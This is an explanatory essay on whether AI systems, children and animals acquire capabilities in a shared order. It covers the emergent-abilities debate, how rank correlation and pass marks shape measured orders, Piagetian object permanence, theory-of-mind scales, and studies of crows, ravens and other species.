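# Do AI systems acquire capabilities in the same order as children and animals?

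## What does it mean for capabilities to emerge in a fixed order?

Human infants acquire many of their abilities in a fairly predictable order. Most sit before they walk and babble before they talk, and doctors use lists of such milestones to check a child's development. AI systems also acquire abilities one after another during training. Some researchers suspect that these systems do so in much the same order whatever their size or design, and that they might even follow the same order as infants and animals.

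A milestone is a capability with a stated test and a pass mark. Its emergence time is the first point at which a learner passes the test, which is an age for a child and may be a training step, a model size or a date for an AI system. Ranking capabilities by emergence time gives an emergence order, and learners have a shared order when their rankings agree to a measurable degree. Nobody expects perfect agreement, so most of the argument is about how closely the rankings agree and why.

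### The hypothesis and its author's second thoughts

A short post on LessWrong, an online forum read by many AI safety researchers, asked whether there are "convergently-ordered developmental milestones for AI". Its author guessed that language models master syntax (how words fit together) before semantics (what they mean), and that a finer ordering might exist for any fixed set of training data. Agents that move through a space and have to remember what they saw might acquire object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight, at a set place in their own sequence. The boldest guess was that AI might roughly follow the sequence seen in crows, other animals and humans, up to general intelligence. If so, seeing how far AI had got along that sequence would help forecasters judge how much remained.

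The author is almost certainly Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes on the forum as TurnTrout, and the post probably dates from around the start of 2023. Turner made the same argument, using the same example of crows, in a footnote to his essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He wanted to know whether experiments on weak systems reveal anything about the early training of much stronger ones. He wrote that he started from intuition and that a colleague then pointed him to *Let's Agree to Agree*, a study in which neural networks of different designs learned to classify the same examples in a similar order. He also claimed that crows and other clever animals reach their milestones in basically the same order as human babies. He explained both similarities by arguing that brains, like many neural networks, learn by predicting their own input, and that this kind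 of learning produces the same concepts in the same order "even across significant scaling and architectural differences".

The two pieces of evidence are less alike than the footnote suggests. The neural networks in a given comparison all learned from the same dataset. Crows and babies have very different brains, but they also learn from fairly similar data, since both grow up among solid objects that fall, block the view and stay where they are when nobody is looking. If crows and babies do share an order, their shared environment could explain it as well as a general principle of learning could.

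Turner's later qualification supports the same point. He added it to the post after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and it appears in the LessWrong thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, which Matthew Barnett (2023) opened that May. Turner now thought the order was "seriously dependent on the training data modalities", meaning the kinds of input a system learns from, such as text, images or movement through a space. He wrote that GPT-4 had no spatial awareness, but he offered no test for this, so it is more an impression than a failed milestone. He was more worried that progress was coming from language models and much less from agents trained together in simulated three-dimensional worlds, which he thought made any developmental ordering far less informative. Someone in the thread objected that the company DeepMind was pursuing simulated worlds, and the reply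 was that this path had been far less successful.

### Three claims of rising strength

The post runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The same-data claim: AI systems that learn from similar data share an emergence order.
2. The universal claim: AI systems share an emergence order whatever their data, scale or architecture (the way a network's parts connect).
3. The infant-order claim: the order that AI systems share is the one that infants and animals follow.

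The infant-order claim implies the universal claim, which in turn implies the same-data claim. Evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one. For example, a hundred language models could all acquire capabilities in the same order, even if no child has ever followed that order.

Turner's qualification drops the universal claim but keeps the same-data claim. It is also compatible with a weaker version of the infant-order claim, that an AI would follow the infant sequence if it learned from something like an infant's experience. A language model's failure to follow that sequence is only weak evidence against this version, because the model never had the relevant input. This version is coherent, but it makes no prediction about systems that learn mainly from text.

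It is also unclear how similar "similar data" must be. At one extreme, the texts are the same and only their order changes. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), reordering the texts for smaller models mainly changed how long training spent in each broad phase of learning, while the phases kept their sequence. The order of the material may therefore matter less than one would think. Changing the material itself is a harder test. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, included two models of the same size, one trained on a mixture rich in computer code and the other mostly on ordinary language. A sceptic could still object that both were trained on text, and that comparing a text-trained model with a robot trained on camera images would better test the universal claim.

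### Three rankings that are easy to confuse

A single set of skills has more than one emergence order, because "first" can mean earliest in training, at the smallest scale, or on the earliest calendar date.

The order over training is the order in which a model acquires skills within one training run. For language models, the most important phase is pretraining, the first and longest, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers set only that task, and it doesn't specify the order in which other abilities appear. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists syntax, code generation and factual recall among the abilities that have come out of pretraining. To find the order, researchers give the same tests to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and note the first checkpoint that passes the test for each skill. Liu and colleagues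 took about twenty checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one).

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example of such a sequence, in models that learn by filling in hidden words. During a brief window of pretraining, parts of the network abruptly began to track specific grammatical relations between words, and the model's prediction error fell steeply at the same time. Grammatical abilities followed. Interfering with the tracking during training showed that these abilities depended on it. This is good evidence for the order of these two steps, but it does not settle whether syntax comes before semantics. That would require testing how well the same checkpoints handle meaning.

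The order in which a model gains capabilities over training most naturally corresponds to the order in which a child gains them with age, since in both cases one learner accumulates experience, but the parallel is loose. A child's brain and body grow, whereas a model normally keeps the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) throughout training. A baby who starts to crawl also changes what it sees and touches, while a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

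The order over scale ranks capabilities by the smallest fully trained model that passes each test. Much of the literature on "emergent abilities" is about this ranking. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and add that people find them intriguing because they seem to appear sharply and unpredictably. Emergence time doesn't imply a sharp or unpredictable change, because even a skill that improves slowly and steadily has a first point at which it passes the test.

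Comparing small and large models is more like comparing species than watching one animal grow up, because a small model does not turn into a large one, just as a pigeon does not turn into a crow. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, a study of a bird in the crow family, notes that some species have full object permanence and others only part of it, measured against the six stages that psychologists describe in humans. Ranking species by how far they get is separate from finding the order in which one young rook passes the stages, and either pattern could hold without the other. Species also differ in much besides brain size, and larger language models have often had more training data than smaller ones, so neither comparison isolates scale.

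Two skills can emerge in one order during training and in the opposite order as models get larger. Suppose even a small model can learn to recall an obscure fact, but only after training on a lot of text, while some kind of reasoning requires a large model, which learns it quickly. A large model will then learn the reasoning before the fact. But if we compare fully trained models from smallest to largest, recall of the fact appears first, because even the small ones have it.

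The order over calendar time ranks capabilities by the date on which the best AI systems first passed tests of them. It most resembles the history of inventions or, loosely, the dates at which evolution first produced an ability in any species, and it has no counterpart in a child's life. No single learner has to go through the sequence. The program that beat the world's best Go players, for example, could not write a paragraph. The dates also depend on what developers chose to build and pay for. One participant in the same LessWrong thread cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an advance with almost no precursor. If the large laboratories had invested in simulated worlds, spatial skills might well have arrived years earlier relative to essay writing.

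This is a difficulty for the original hypothesis. Its evidence from crows and babies is about the age at which each capability appears, and its evidence from neural networks is about the point in training, but a forecaster wants to know the date. The rankings would match if each year's best system were the same kind of learner as last year's with more training. That may be approximately true for stretches of time, but it is an extra assumption that the developmental evidence doesn't support.

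### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and with no relation between them it tends to fall near 0. To compute it, take the difference d between the two ranks of each skill, square the differences, add them up, and put the total into

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

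where n is the number of skills and no two skills tie. With five skills the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120. The three learners below are invented.

| Skill | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Putting it in capitals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Forming its plural | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Translating it | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Learner B acquires the skills in A's order, except that two neighbouring skills are swapped. Each has moved one place, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Learner C acquires copying last and the other skills in A's order. Copying has moved four places and each of the other four skills has moved one, so Σd² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

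Four of the five skills are in the same relative order in A and C, even though a value of 0 normally suggests that two rankings are unrelated. Of the ten possible pairs of skills, six are in the same order in both rankings.

In a long list, the same displacement barely lowers ρ. Moving the first of n skills to the end gives ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is about 0.93 for 91 skills, the number of tasks in the suite that Liu and colleagues describe. So ρ can be high over many skills even if one of them, possibly object permanence, is far out of place. In a short list, a high ρ is more likely to arise by chance. Five skills can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders agree with a given order at 0.9 or better, so a random order would match that well about once in 24 tries.

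Ties also complicate the order. About twenty checkpoints are too few to separate 91 skills, and some skills never emerge. For example, most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed at zero throughout training. Liu and colleagues put the skills that a model had not acquired by the end of training in a shared last place. This is sensible, but it means that when two models fail at the same tasks, their joint failure tends to count as agreement about order.

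### How the test and the pass mark shape the order

The order in which capabilities emerge can depend on the pass mark. A model's score on simple word problems might climb early and level off at 60 per cent, while its translation score starts rising late but quickly reaches 95. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, word problems come first. Raising the mark to 80 puts translation first, and the same model never passes on word problems.

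Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters. With a fixed pass mark of 50 per cent accuracy, the average ρ across 36 pairs of models was 0.86. Requiring 80 per cent at three checkpoints in a row lowered it to 0.79. The average fell to 0.53 with a relative mark, which counts a skill as emerging when the model reaches half of its own eventual best score on that task. The lowest ρ for any pair under that mark was 0.09.

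They suspect that the relative mark is at fault. A weak model that peaks at 4 per cent on some task would "pass" at 2 per cent without being competent, whereas a fixed mark set above chance detects when the skill begins to work. This is plausible for weak models, but fixed marks are also biased, because a hard task will tend to cross 50 per cent late, or never, in every model. Part of the high agreement may therefore reflect a shared ranking of difficulty rather than a common timetable. Shared difficulty might be good enough for predicting what comes next, but it is weaker evidence that learning unfolds through the same stages everywhere.

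The scoring rule can also create an apparent order. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets half of one-digit answers right when p is 0.5, but half of five-digit answers only when p reaches 0.87, because the chance of getting all five digits right is p⁵. The ability to produce longer answers will therefore seem to emerge later, even though the skill per digit is identical. Giving credit for each correct digit would remove the gap.

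Schaeffer and colleagues built their case on this kind of effect, arguing that for the same task and model outputs, a researcher can choose one metric that shows an ability appearing suddenly with scale and another that shows steady improvement. The computer scientist Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, disagreed. Quanta Magazine reported his argument that for something like arithmetic, only the right answer matters, and in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* he wrote that the critics had not convincingly debunked the phenomenon. Commenters in the LessWrong thread split along similar lines. One complained that accuracy was the natural choice, made before anyone knew the results, while the smoother metrics came afterwards to explain the jumps away. Another replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is an ordinary idea that people seldom apply to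 human students because it is more work.

The debate over how sharply capabilities emerge matters less for their order than it may seem. Stretching or compressing a test's scale doesn't change when a capability emerges, as long as the pass mark moves to match. But the order can change with the pass marks chosen for different tests, and there is no way to establish that 50 per cent on pronouns is equivalent to 50 per cent on arithmetic. At best, researchers can fix the tests and pass marks before looking at the results, then report whether the order holds under other reasonable choices.

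Comparing AI with children adds another problem, because a system can pass a test without having the capability being tested. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, researchers tried to address this by giving children and trained agents the same three object permanence tasks and a range of control tasks. They also tested agents that moved at random and agents that followed hand-written rules, to see how well an agent could do without understanding hidden objects. The children did well on all the tasks. The trained agents had mixed results, and their performance across the two kinds of task gave no sign of robust object permanence in any of them. A researcher who looked only at an agent's best object permanence task might have recorded an emergence time for a capability the agent did not have.

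## Do human infants reach their milestones in a fixed order?

The argument for a fixed order in children goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In the 1920s and 1930s he hid toys from his own three babies and wrote down when and how they searched. From this and later work with older children, he concluded that thinking develops through four stages. Until about age two, in the sensorimotor stage, babies know the world through what they perceive and do. In the preoperational stage, children use words and images to stand for absent things but reason about them poorly. From about seven, in the concrete operational stage, they reason logically about things they can handle. In the formal operational stage, which starts at eleven or later, they reason about abstractions and hypotheses.

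Piaget held that every child goes through the same stages in the same order, without skipping any, because each stage reorganises the abilities of the one before. He thought the ages could vary, since schooling or culture might speed a child up or slow it down.

### The stages of object permanence

Piaget divided the sensorimotor stage into six smaller ones and described how babies deal with vanished objects in each. The ages are approximate.

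| Stage | Age in months | What the baby does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 to 4 | Follows a moving object with its eyes but does not search once the object has gone |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | Grabs a toy that sticks out from under a cloth, but gives up if the cloth covers all of it |
| 4 | 8 to 12 | Lifts the cloth to get a fully covered toy, but makes the A-not-B error |
| 5 | 12 to 18 | Searches in the last place where it saw the toy go |
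| 6 | 18 to 24 | Finds the toy after a move that it could not see |

To test for the A-not-B error, an adult hides a toy under cloth A a few times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy under cloth B while the baby watches. A baby who makes the error lifts cloth A. Piaget took this to mean that the baby does not yet think of the toy as having its own location, independent of the action that uncovered it before.

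Later experiments make that reading doubtful. Adele Diamond (1985) tested the same infants repeatedly between about seven and twelve months and found that the error depended on how long they had to wait before reaching. The delay needed to produce it grew by about two seconds a month. A baby could therefore be in stage 5 with no delay and in stage 4 with a five-second delay. In *Knowing in the Context of Acting*, Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues (1999) produced the error with two visible lids and no hidden toy. Habit and short memory seem to explain at least part of the error.

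Stage 6 requires the baby to find a toy after an invisible displacement. The adult puts the toy in a small box, moves the box under a cloth, leaves the toy there and shows the baby the empty box. The baby never sees the toy arrive under the cloth, so it has to infer where the toy went.

Ina Uzgiris and J. McVicker Hunt turned Piaget's observations into a standard test in *Assessment in Infancy* (1975). Their scale for object permanence has fifteen tasks, starting with following a moving object, then finding toys hidden under one cloth, then under one of several cloths, and ending with a series of invisible displacements. The scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks the tasks without fixing an age for each. A baby who passes a late task should also pass the earlier ones. This makes it convenient for comparing very different learners, and researchers have given it to many animals.

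### Earlier knowledge, on a different test

A baby who does not lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it may still know that the toy is there but be unable to plan two actions in a row and carry them out with clumsy hands. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) removed the need for these actions in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* by measuring only how long babies looked.

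In one experiment, five-month-old babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the other, the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at this impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to block the screen. Baillargeon later reported the same result for some babies of three and a half months. In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and colleagues found that babies of two and a half months looked longer when a ball seemed to have rolled through a solid barrier behind a screen.

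Spelke built a theory of core knowledge on results like these. She holds that infants have several innate systems for understanding particular parts of the world. Kaicher, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?*, list them as objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. If Spelke is right, knowledge of hidden objects is hardly a milestone, because babies have it from the start and develop the ability to use it over their first two years.

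Kaicher and colleagues doubt that Spelke's six systems form a distinct class. One-month-olds already divide speech sounds into categories, and newborns can distinguish patterns of syllables, but Spelke's list includes neither ability. This matters for any comparison with AI because a list of what infants know first depends partly on which early abilities a theorist counts.

Researchers also dispute whether looking time measures knowledge. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer (1999) argued in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon* that babies may simply prefer to watch a screen that moves further. Baillargeon's control babies saw the same swings with no box in the way and showed no such preference, but they had also been familiarised with the screen beforehand. Rivera and colleagues left out that familiarisation and found that babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible.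 A difference in looking time shows that a baby distinguishes two events, but researchers need further controls to find out why the baby looks longer at one of them.

Blumberg and Adolph, in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), raise a more basic problem. Researchers who infer a thought from a movement normally assume that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, produced the movement. Blumberg and Adolph argue that in newborns it doesn't. In kittens, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produced movement at only 5 per cent of the tested sites before 60 days of age, and at about 67 per cent a month later. In humans, a stroke in the cortex around birth typically causes no visible disability until at least six months. The brainstem can produce complex movements, including eye movements, without the cortex. So either the knowledge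 attributed to newborns is in older parts of the brain, in which case it does not simply continue into adult thought, or their movements are poor evidence of it.

Two groups of infancy researchers objected, among other things, that the argument relied on rodents and might discredit looking-time studies of older babies. Blumberg and Adolph replied in *Infant action and cognition* with added evidence from macaques, but conceded that they had found no cortical stimulation studies of eye movements in any species. Indirect evidence suggests that the human cortex gains control of the eyes somewhere between three and six months. Their argument is therefore strongest against claims about newborns and fairly weak against claims about the five-month-olds in the drawbridge study.

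Even if one accepts the looking-time results, they do not replace the reaching results. In *Where's the Ball?*, Neil Berthier and colleagues (2000) gave toddlers a search version of the barrier problem. A ball rolled behind a screen with four doors, and the top of a barrier stuck out above the screen, showing where the ball must have stopped. Two-year-olds mostly opened the wrong door, and only three-year-olds chose reliably. Children therefore appear to know that a barrier stops a ball before they can sit up if the test measures looking, but only after they can run if it measures searching.

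The position of object permanence in the order also depends on the test. Babies start to crawl at 8.5 months on average, according to Medical Xpress (2023), and nearly all can walk alone by about eighteen months. Object permanence appears well before crawling on the drawbridge test, at about the same time as crawling on Piaget's stage 4 test, and usually after walking on the invisible displacement test. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI acquires object permanence at the same point in the order as a child has to choose one of these tests first.

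### Sitting, crawling and walking

Movement is easier to score, since an observer can see whether a baby is standing. Early researchers thought that babies sat, crawled and walked in that order as their bodies matured. Science News' *Culture helps shape when babies learn to walk* points out that this view rested on a small set of American babies. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) provided a much better test. Trained fieldworkers followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, visiting monthly in the first year and every two months in the second, while the children's carers kept separate records. These are the ages by which 1 per cent and 99 per cent of the children had reached each milestone:

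| Milestone | 1st percentile (months) | 99th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Walking alone | 8.2 | 17.6 |

The age windows for the milestones overlap a great deal. A few children walk alone at an age when a few others cannot yet sit. This overlap doesn't show the order within any one child, so researchers have to follow the same children over time, as the WHO team did. Leaving crawling aside, about 90 per cent of the children reached the other five milestones in a common sequence. That is strong agreement, though many of the other sequences are physically impossible anyway.

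Crawling is the exception, since 4.3 per cent of children in the WHO sample never crawled on hands and knees. Babies who don't crawl this way may roll or scoot along on their bottoms, and they still learn to walk. *Can Clinical Assessment of Postural Control Explain Locomotive Body Function*, a paper on children with cerebral palsy, notes that some screening checklists have dropped crawling because it varies between cultures. The paper still treats crawling as a sign of how far the nervous system has matured, which it could be even if walking doesn't depend on it.

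Crawling has its own prerequisites. *Crawl Position Depends on Specific Earlier Motor Skills* describes babies getting up onto their hands and knees in the seventh month, a month or two before they start crawling. So a milestone can have prerequisites without being a prerequisite for any later skill.

### Understanding other minds

Theory of mind is the understanding that people act on their own desires and beliefs. In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), Henry Wellman and David Liu tested 75 children aged about three to six and a half. Five of their tasks formed a scale, meaning that children who passed a harder task usually passed the easier ones too.

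| Task | What the child has to understand | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Someone else may want a different snack from the one the child likes | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | Someone else may think a cat is in the garage when the child thinks it is in the bushes | 84% |
| Knowledge access | Someone who never looked in a drawer does not know what it holds | 73% |
| False belief | Someone who sees a closed plaster box will wrongly expect plasters in it | 59% |
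| Hidden emotion | A boy may smile while feeling sad | 32% |

Unlike the WHO team, Wellman and Liu saw each child only once, so they had to infer the order from patterns of passes and failures. Five tasks allow 32 patterns. Only six of these fit a strict order, in which a child passes every task up to some point and fails all the rest. Sixty of the 75 children, or 80 per cent, showed one of those six patterns.

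The 80 per cent figure overstates the evidence for a fixed order. If passing one task were unrelated to passing another, about 58 per cent of children would still fit one of the six patterns, because almost everyone passes the first task and few pass the last. The evidence for an order is the 22-point difference, which is real but not enormous, and some of it must come from older children doing better on every task.

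Replications have mostly supported the scale. Hiller, Weber and Young found in *The validity and scalability of the theory of mind scale* that the five tasks also scaled in 68 children aged two to five. A German study of 107 children, *Skalierung von "Theory of Mind"-Aufgaben*, also confirmed the progression, but the children did better and fitted the scale more closely when they were given the tasks in order of difficulty rather than in an arbitrary order. Part of the apparent sequence may therefore depend on the order in which the tester presents the tasks.

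The middle of the sequence is less stable across cultures. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and found a common sequence along with cultural differences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp knowledge access before diverse beliefs, the reverse of the Western order. In *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) predicted the same reversal in Iran and found it when they compared 58 Iranian with 77 Australian children aged three to six. The two groups did equally well overall, so a general delay among the Iranian children does not explain the difference.

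The proposed reason is that Chinese parents emphasise knowing when they talk with their children, while American parents talk more about thinking. Shahaeian and colleagues similarly point to Iranian families' emphasis on respecting elders, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge. Their successful prediction supports this explanation, although Iran and Australia differ in many other ways. The reversal is also small, since it swaps only two adjacent steps and leaves ρ at 0.9.

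Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign fluently encounter much less talk about thoughts and feelings, so they may not reach until adolescence what hearing children reach before school. Yet in the United States and Australia they pass the tasks in the same order as hearing children. Autistic children, however, tend to pass the hidden-emotion task before the false-belief task. Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in *The Mind Behind the Message*, tested 184 children who were deaf, autistic or typically developing, or had Asperger syndrome, and found that understanding sarcasm was a sixth step in all the groups.

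As with hidden toys, some researchers have used looking time to argue for a much earlier age, in this case that infants understand false beliefs at fifteen months. Most children cannot show this understanding in words until they are four or five. The encyclopedia calls the infant findings contentious and says most researchers still place theory of mind in the preschool years. If the infant findings held up, researchers would have to retest the whole scale using looking time before saying which abilities come first.

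### One child at several stages

Piaget expected each stage to have a broad effect on a child's thinking, but he noticed that children apply the same reasoning to some problems years before others. A child of seven may understand that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage leaves the amount of clay unchanged, but still think its weight has changed. Many children take another two years to get weight right, and longer for volume. Piaget called this time lag *décalage* and never explained it very well.

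One explanation is that children learn much of what they know in a particular setting and do not automatically carry it to another. Karen Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, put nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap. When sitting, which they had practised for months, the babies refused to lean out over gaps that were too wide. When crawling, which was newer to them, the same babies tried to reach across and fell in (an experimenter caught them). Whether a baby seems to understand gaps therefore depends on the posture in which it is tested.

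Different domains also require different abilities. Finding a toy depends on memory and control of the hands, while a spoken false belief task depends on language, which develops in its own order. A child with poor hearing and good coordination could be ahead at finding the toy and years behind on the false belief task. Uzgiris and Hunt allowed for this by assessing babies on separate scales for objects, imitation, causality and other domains, without assigning an overall stage. The order of milestones can therefore be consistent within each domain even when children progress through the domains independently.

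### Which sequences are firm

The order of two skills is most consistent when the later skill includes the earlier one. A child cannot walk alone without being able to bear its own weight, and it can hardly track a toy through a series of hidden moves if it does not search for hidden toys. Many steps in the Uzgiris and Hunt scale build on earlier ones in this way. Their order is dependable but less surprising, because any learner, including a machine, would probably pass the simpler version first.

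Biological maturation can also produce a fixed order of development. Blumberg and Adolph cite an analysis of 271 developmental events in 18 mammals, ranging from the growth of nerve connections to eye opening and first steps. The events occurred in the same order across species, though their timing varied. Maturation may therefore explain why two human abilities appear in a fixed order even if neither helps a child learn the other. An artificial network has no growing nervous system to impose such an order.

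Other sequences are only typical. Crawling usually precedes walking, but some children skip it, so it is not a prerequisite. Children understand diverse beliefs before knowledge access in some countries and after it in others, so neither can be strictly necessary for the other. The rest of the theory-of-mind scale falls somewhere between a typical order and a necessary one. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes the stepwise course as generally accepted but leaves open whether each step is causally necessary. To find out, researchers would need to find children who miss a step, or teach one step and see whether the next comes sooner, because observing more children in the same order would not answer the question.

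## Do other animals pass the same milestones in the same order?

Turner's claim about crows and babies is that a chick, as it grows up, should pass its tests in the same order as an infant. People often combine this with the separate claim that species can be ranked by how far they get along the infant sequence. That ranking could fail even if every young animal followed the infant order, because one species might get furthest with hidden objects and another with numbers.

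### Five young crows

Hoffmann, Rüttler and Nieder (2011) tested the crow claim most directly, in *Ontogeny of object permanence and object tracking in the carrion crow*. They raised six carrion crows by hand and gave them the fifteen tasks of Uzgiris and Hunt's infant scale, hiding mealworms instead of toys. One bird never cooperated, so the results come from five.

If a tester moves on to task 6 only after a bird has passed task 5, the bird will master the tasks in that order whatever its abilities. To avoid this, Hoffmann and colleagues gave each crow three tasks per session, three times a week. The first was always the next task on the human scale. A computer program picked the other two roughly at random from the tasks the bird had not yet mastered. A crow mastered a task by getting the first three trials right, or five out of six. Two mistakes ended the task for that session, which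 limited how much the birds could learn from the testing.

The crows could follow a moving worm at 20 days, the youngest age tested. They pulled out a partly hidden worm at about five and a half weeks and found a fully hidden one a few days later. All five then made the A-not-B error, and they stopped making it at about nine weeks. Four of them eventually mastered every task except the last, task 15, and the fifth also never passed tasks 11 and 12. In task 15, the experimenter's closed hand passes behind three screens and leaves the worm behind the first, so the crow has to search backwards from the third. The crows gave up after looking behind the third screen.

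The crows mastered the tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, then 5, 6 and 7 at about the same time, then 9, 14, 13, 12, 8 and 11. Across the fourteen tasks they passed, the rank correlation with the human scale was 0.815. The squared rank differences add up to 84, and tasks 8 and 10 account for 50 of that.

Task 10, the simplest invisible displacement, uses only one cover, and the crows passed it before any of the Stage 5 tasks. In task 8, forceps carry the worm under three covers in turn and leave it under the last. The crows passed this task later than almost every other task, and they seemed to have trouble paying attention for that long.

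Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Piaget's sequence of stages holds for crows. This slightly overstates the result, since all five birds went straight from Stage 4 to a Stage 6 task, and the average ages for Stages 5 and 6 did not differ significantly. The testing schedule also favoured the human order, because a crow was given the next task on the human scale at every session but later tasks only when the program picked them. The crows' order still matches the human one far better than chance, though much of the match comes from tasks that build on earlier ones.

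### Where other species stop

Researchers have given versions of these tasks to many other animals. The table combines results that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, the finding on ring doves reported in *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017), and older work on cats and dogs.

| Species | Highest stage of object permanence | A-not-B error on the way? |
|---|---|---|
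| Great apes | 6 | Yes |
| Eurasian jays | 6 | No |
| Magpies | 6, except task 15 | No |
| Ravens | 6, except task 15 | Yes |
| Carrion crows | 6, except task 15 | Yes |
| Monkeys | 5, with disputed evidence for 6 | Yes |
| Dogs | 5, with disputed evidence for 6 | No |
| Cats | 5 | No |
| Ring doves | 4 | Yes |

No species in the table passes a late stage while failing an early one. The A-not-B error is not a necessary step, since jays and magpies avoid it, although ravens make it. Some researchers thought that jays and magpies avoid it because they hide food in many places and must resist going back to the same one, but ravens also hide a great deal of food. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the error comes from immature self-control, which would fit the evidence from babies that habit and short memory cause at least part of it.

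It is easy to assign a species to the wrong stage, as studies of dogs show. Dogs seemed to pass tests of invisible displacement until Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues (2004) varied where the experimenter left the empty container. The dogs succeeded only when it was next to the correct hiding place, so they had probably been searching near the container.

Species differ far more in the age at which they pass the stages than in the order. Jays passed Stage 6 at about 7 weeks, carrion crows at 13 and ravens at 14, all between two and three times their nestling periods. Magpies took 26 weeks, almost seven times their nestling period, but much of the delay may be because researchers tested them only once a week from task 8 onwards and kept strictly to the human sequence.

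Hidden objects are one part of Piaget's sensorimotor period, which also includes skills such as using one thing to get another. Jacobs, Kabadayi and Osvath (2019), in *The Development of Sensorimotor Cognition in Common Ravens*, looked for 37 behaviours in five young ravens. Earlier studies had assigned each behaviour to a stage. Preening counts as Stage 2, pulling a string to get the object tied to it as Stage 4, and repeatedly dropping something to watch it fall as Stage 5. They checked for all 37 in every session, so the testing imposed no order. The average ages for Stages 2 to 6 were 4.7, 5.0, 6.8, 7.3 and 8.5 weeks. They also compared the ravens with published results for twelve other species, including parakeets, cats, wolves, monkeys, apes and humans. All thirteen species went through the stages in the same order, and differed only in how fast they developed and the last stage they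 reached.

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. Many of the species appear in only one study with few animals, some methods did not suit the species, and some studies ended too early. All thirteen species are also fairly helpless at birth. A domestic chick, which sees and walks soon after hatching, might start at a later stage.

The stage labels also hide differences. Some researchers report that macaques lack the repetitive play with objects that is typical of Stage 3, while ravens do it constantly. A macaque that reaches Stage 4 has therefore skipped a typical Stage 3 behavior, even if it has not skipped the whole stage. Stage 6 is supposed to show that an animal can solve a problem in its head before acting. But the ravens qualified by bunching up a cloth, wrapping an object in it and hanging it over a perch, which they might do without imagining anything beforehand.

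### Walking, and what brain size predicts

Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, small carnivores within days or weeks, and humans after about a year. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset*, compared 24 mammal species, counting from conception instead of birth. Adult brain mass explained 94 per cent of the variation in when they start to walk, according to ENN's *Brain Size Predicts the Time it Takes Mammals to Walk* (2009). A model based on the other 23 species predicted the human age almost exactly.

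By this measure, human babies walk on schedule. Sheep and elk have fairly large brains and need to run soon after birth. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that they have longer pregnancies, so that birth comes later in the sequence, rather than faster development of the circuits for walking.

Blumberg and Adolph's evidence that developmental events follow a common order in mammals fits this pattern. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) adds that their relative timing is also similar across species. A single model's predictions correlate with the observed ages at 0.993, although such a high correlation is easier to get when the ages range from days to years. The model is much less informative about skills that depend on what an animal has learned.

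### Apes and children at the same age

Even if brains mature in the same order, the relative timing of mental skills can differ between species. In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) tested 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged about two to four. Five tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that works. Nine were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or working out what they were trying to do.

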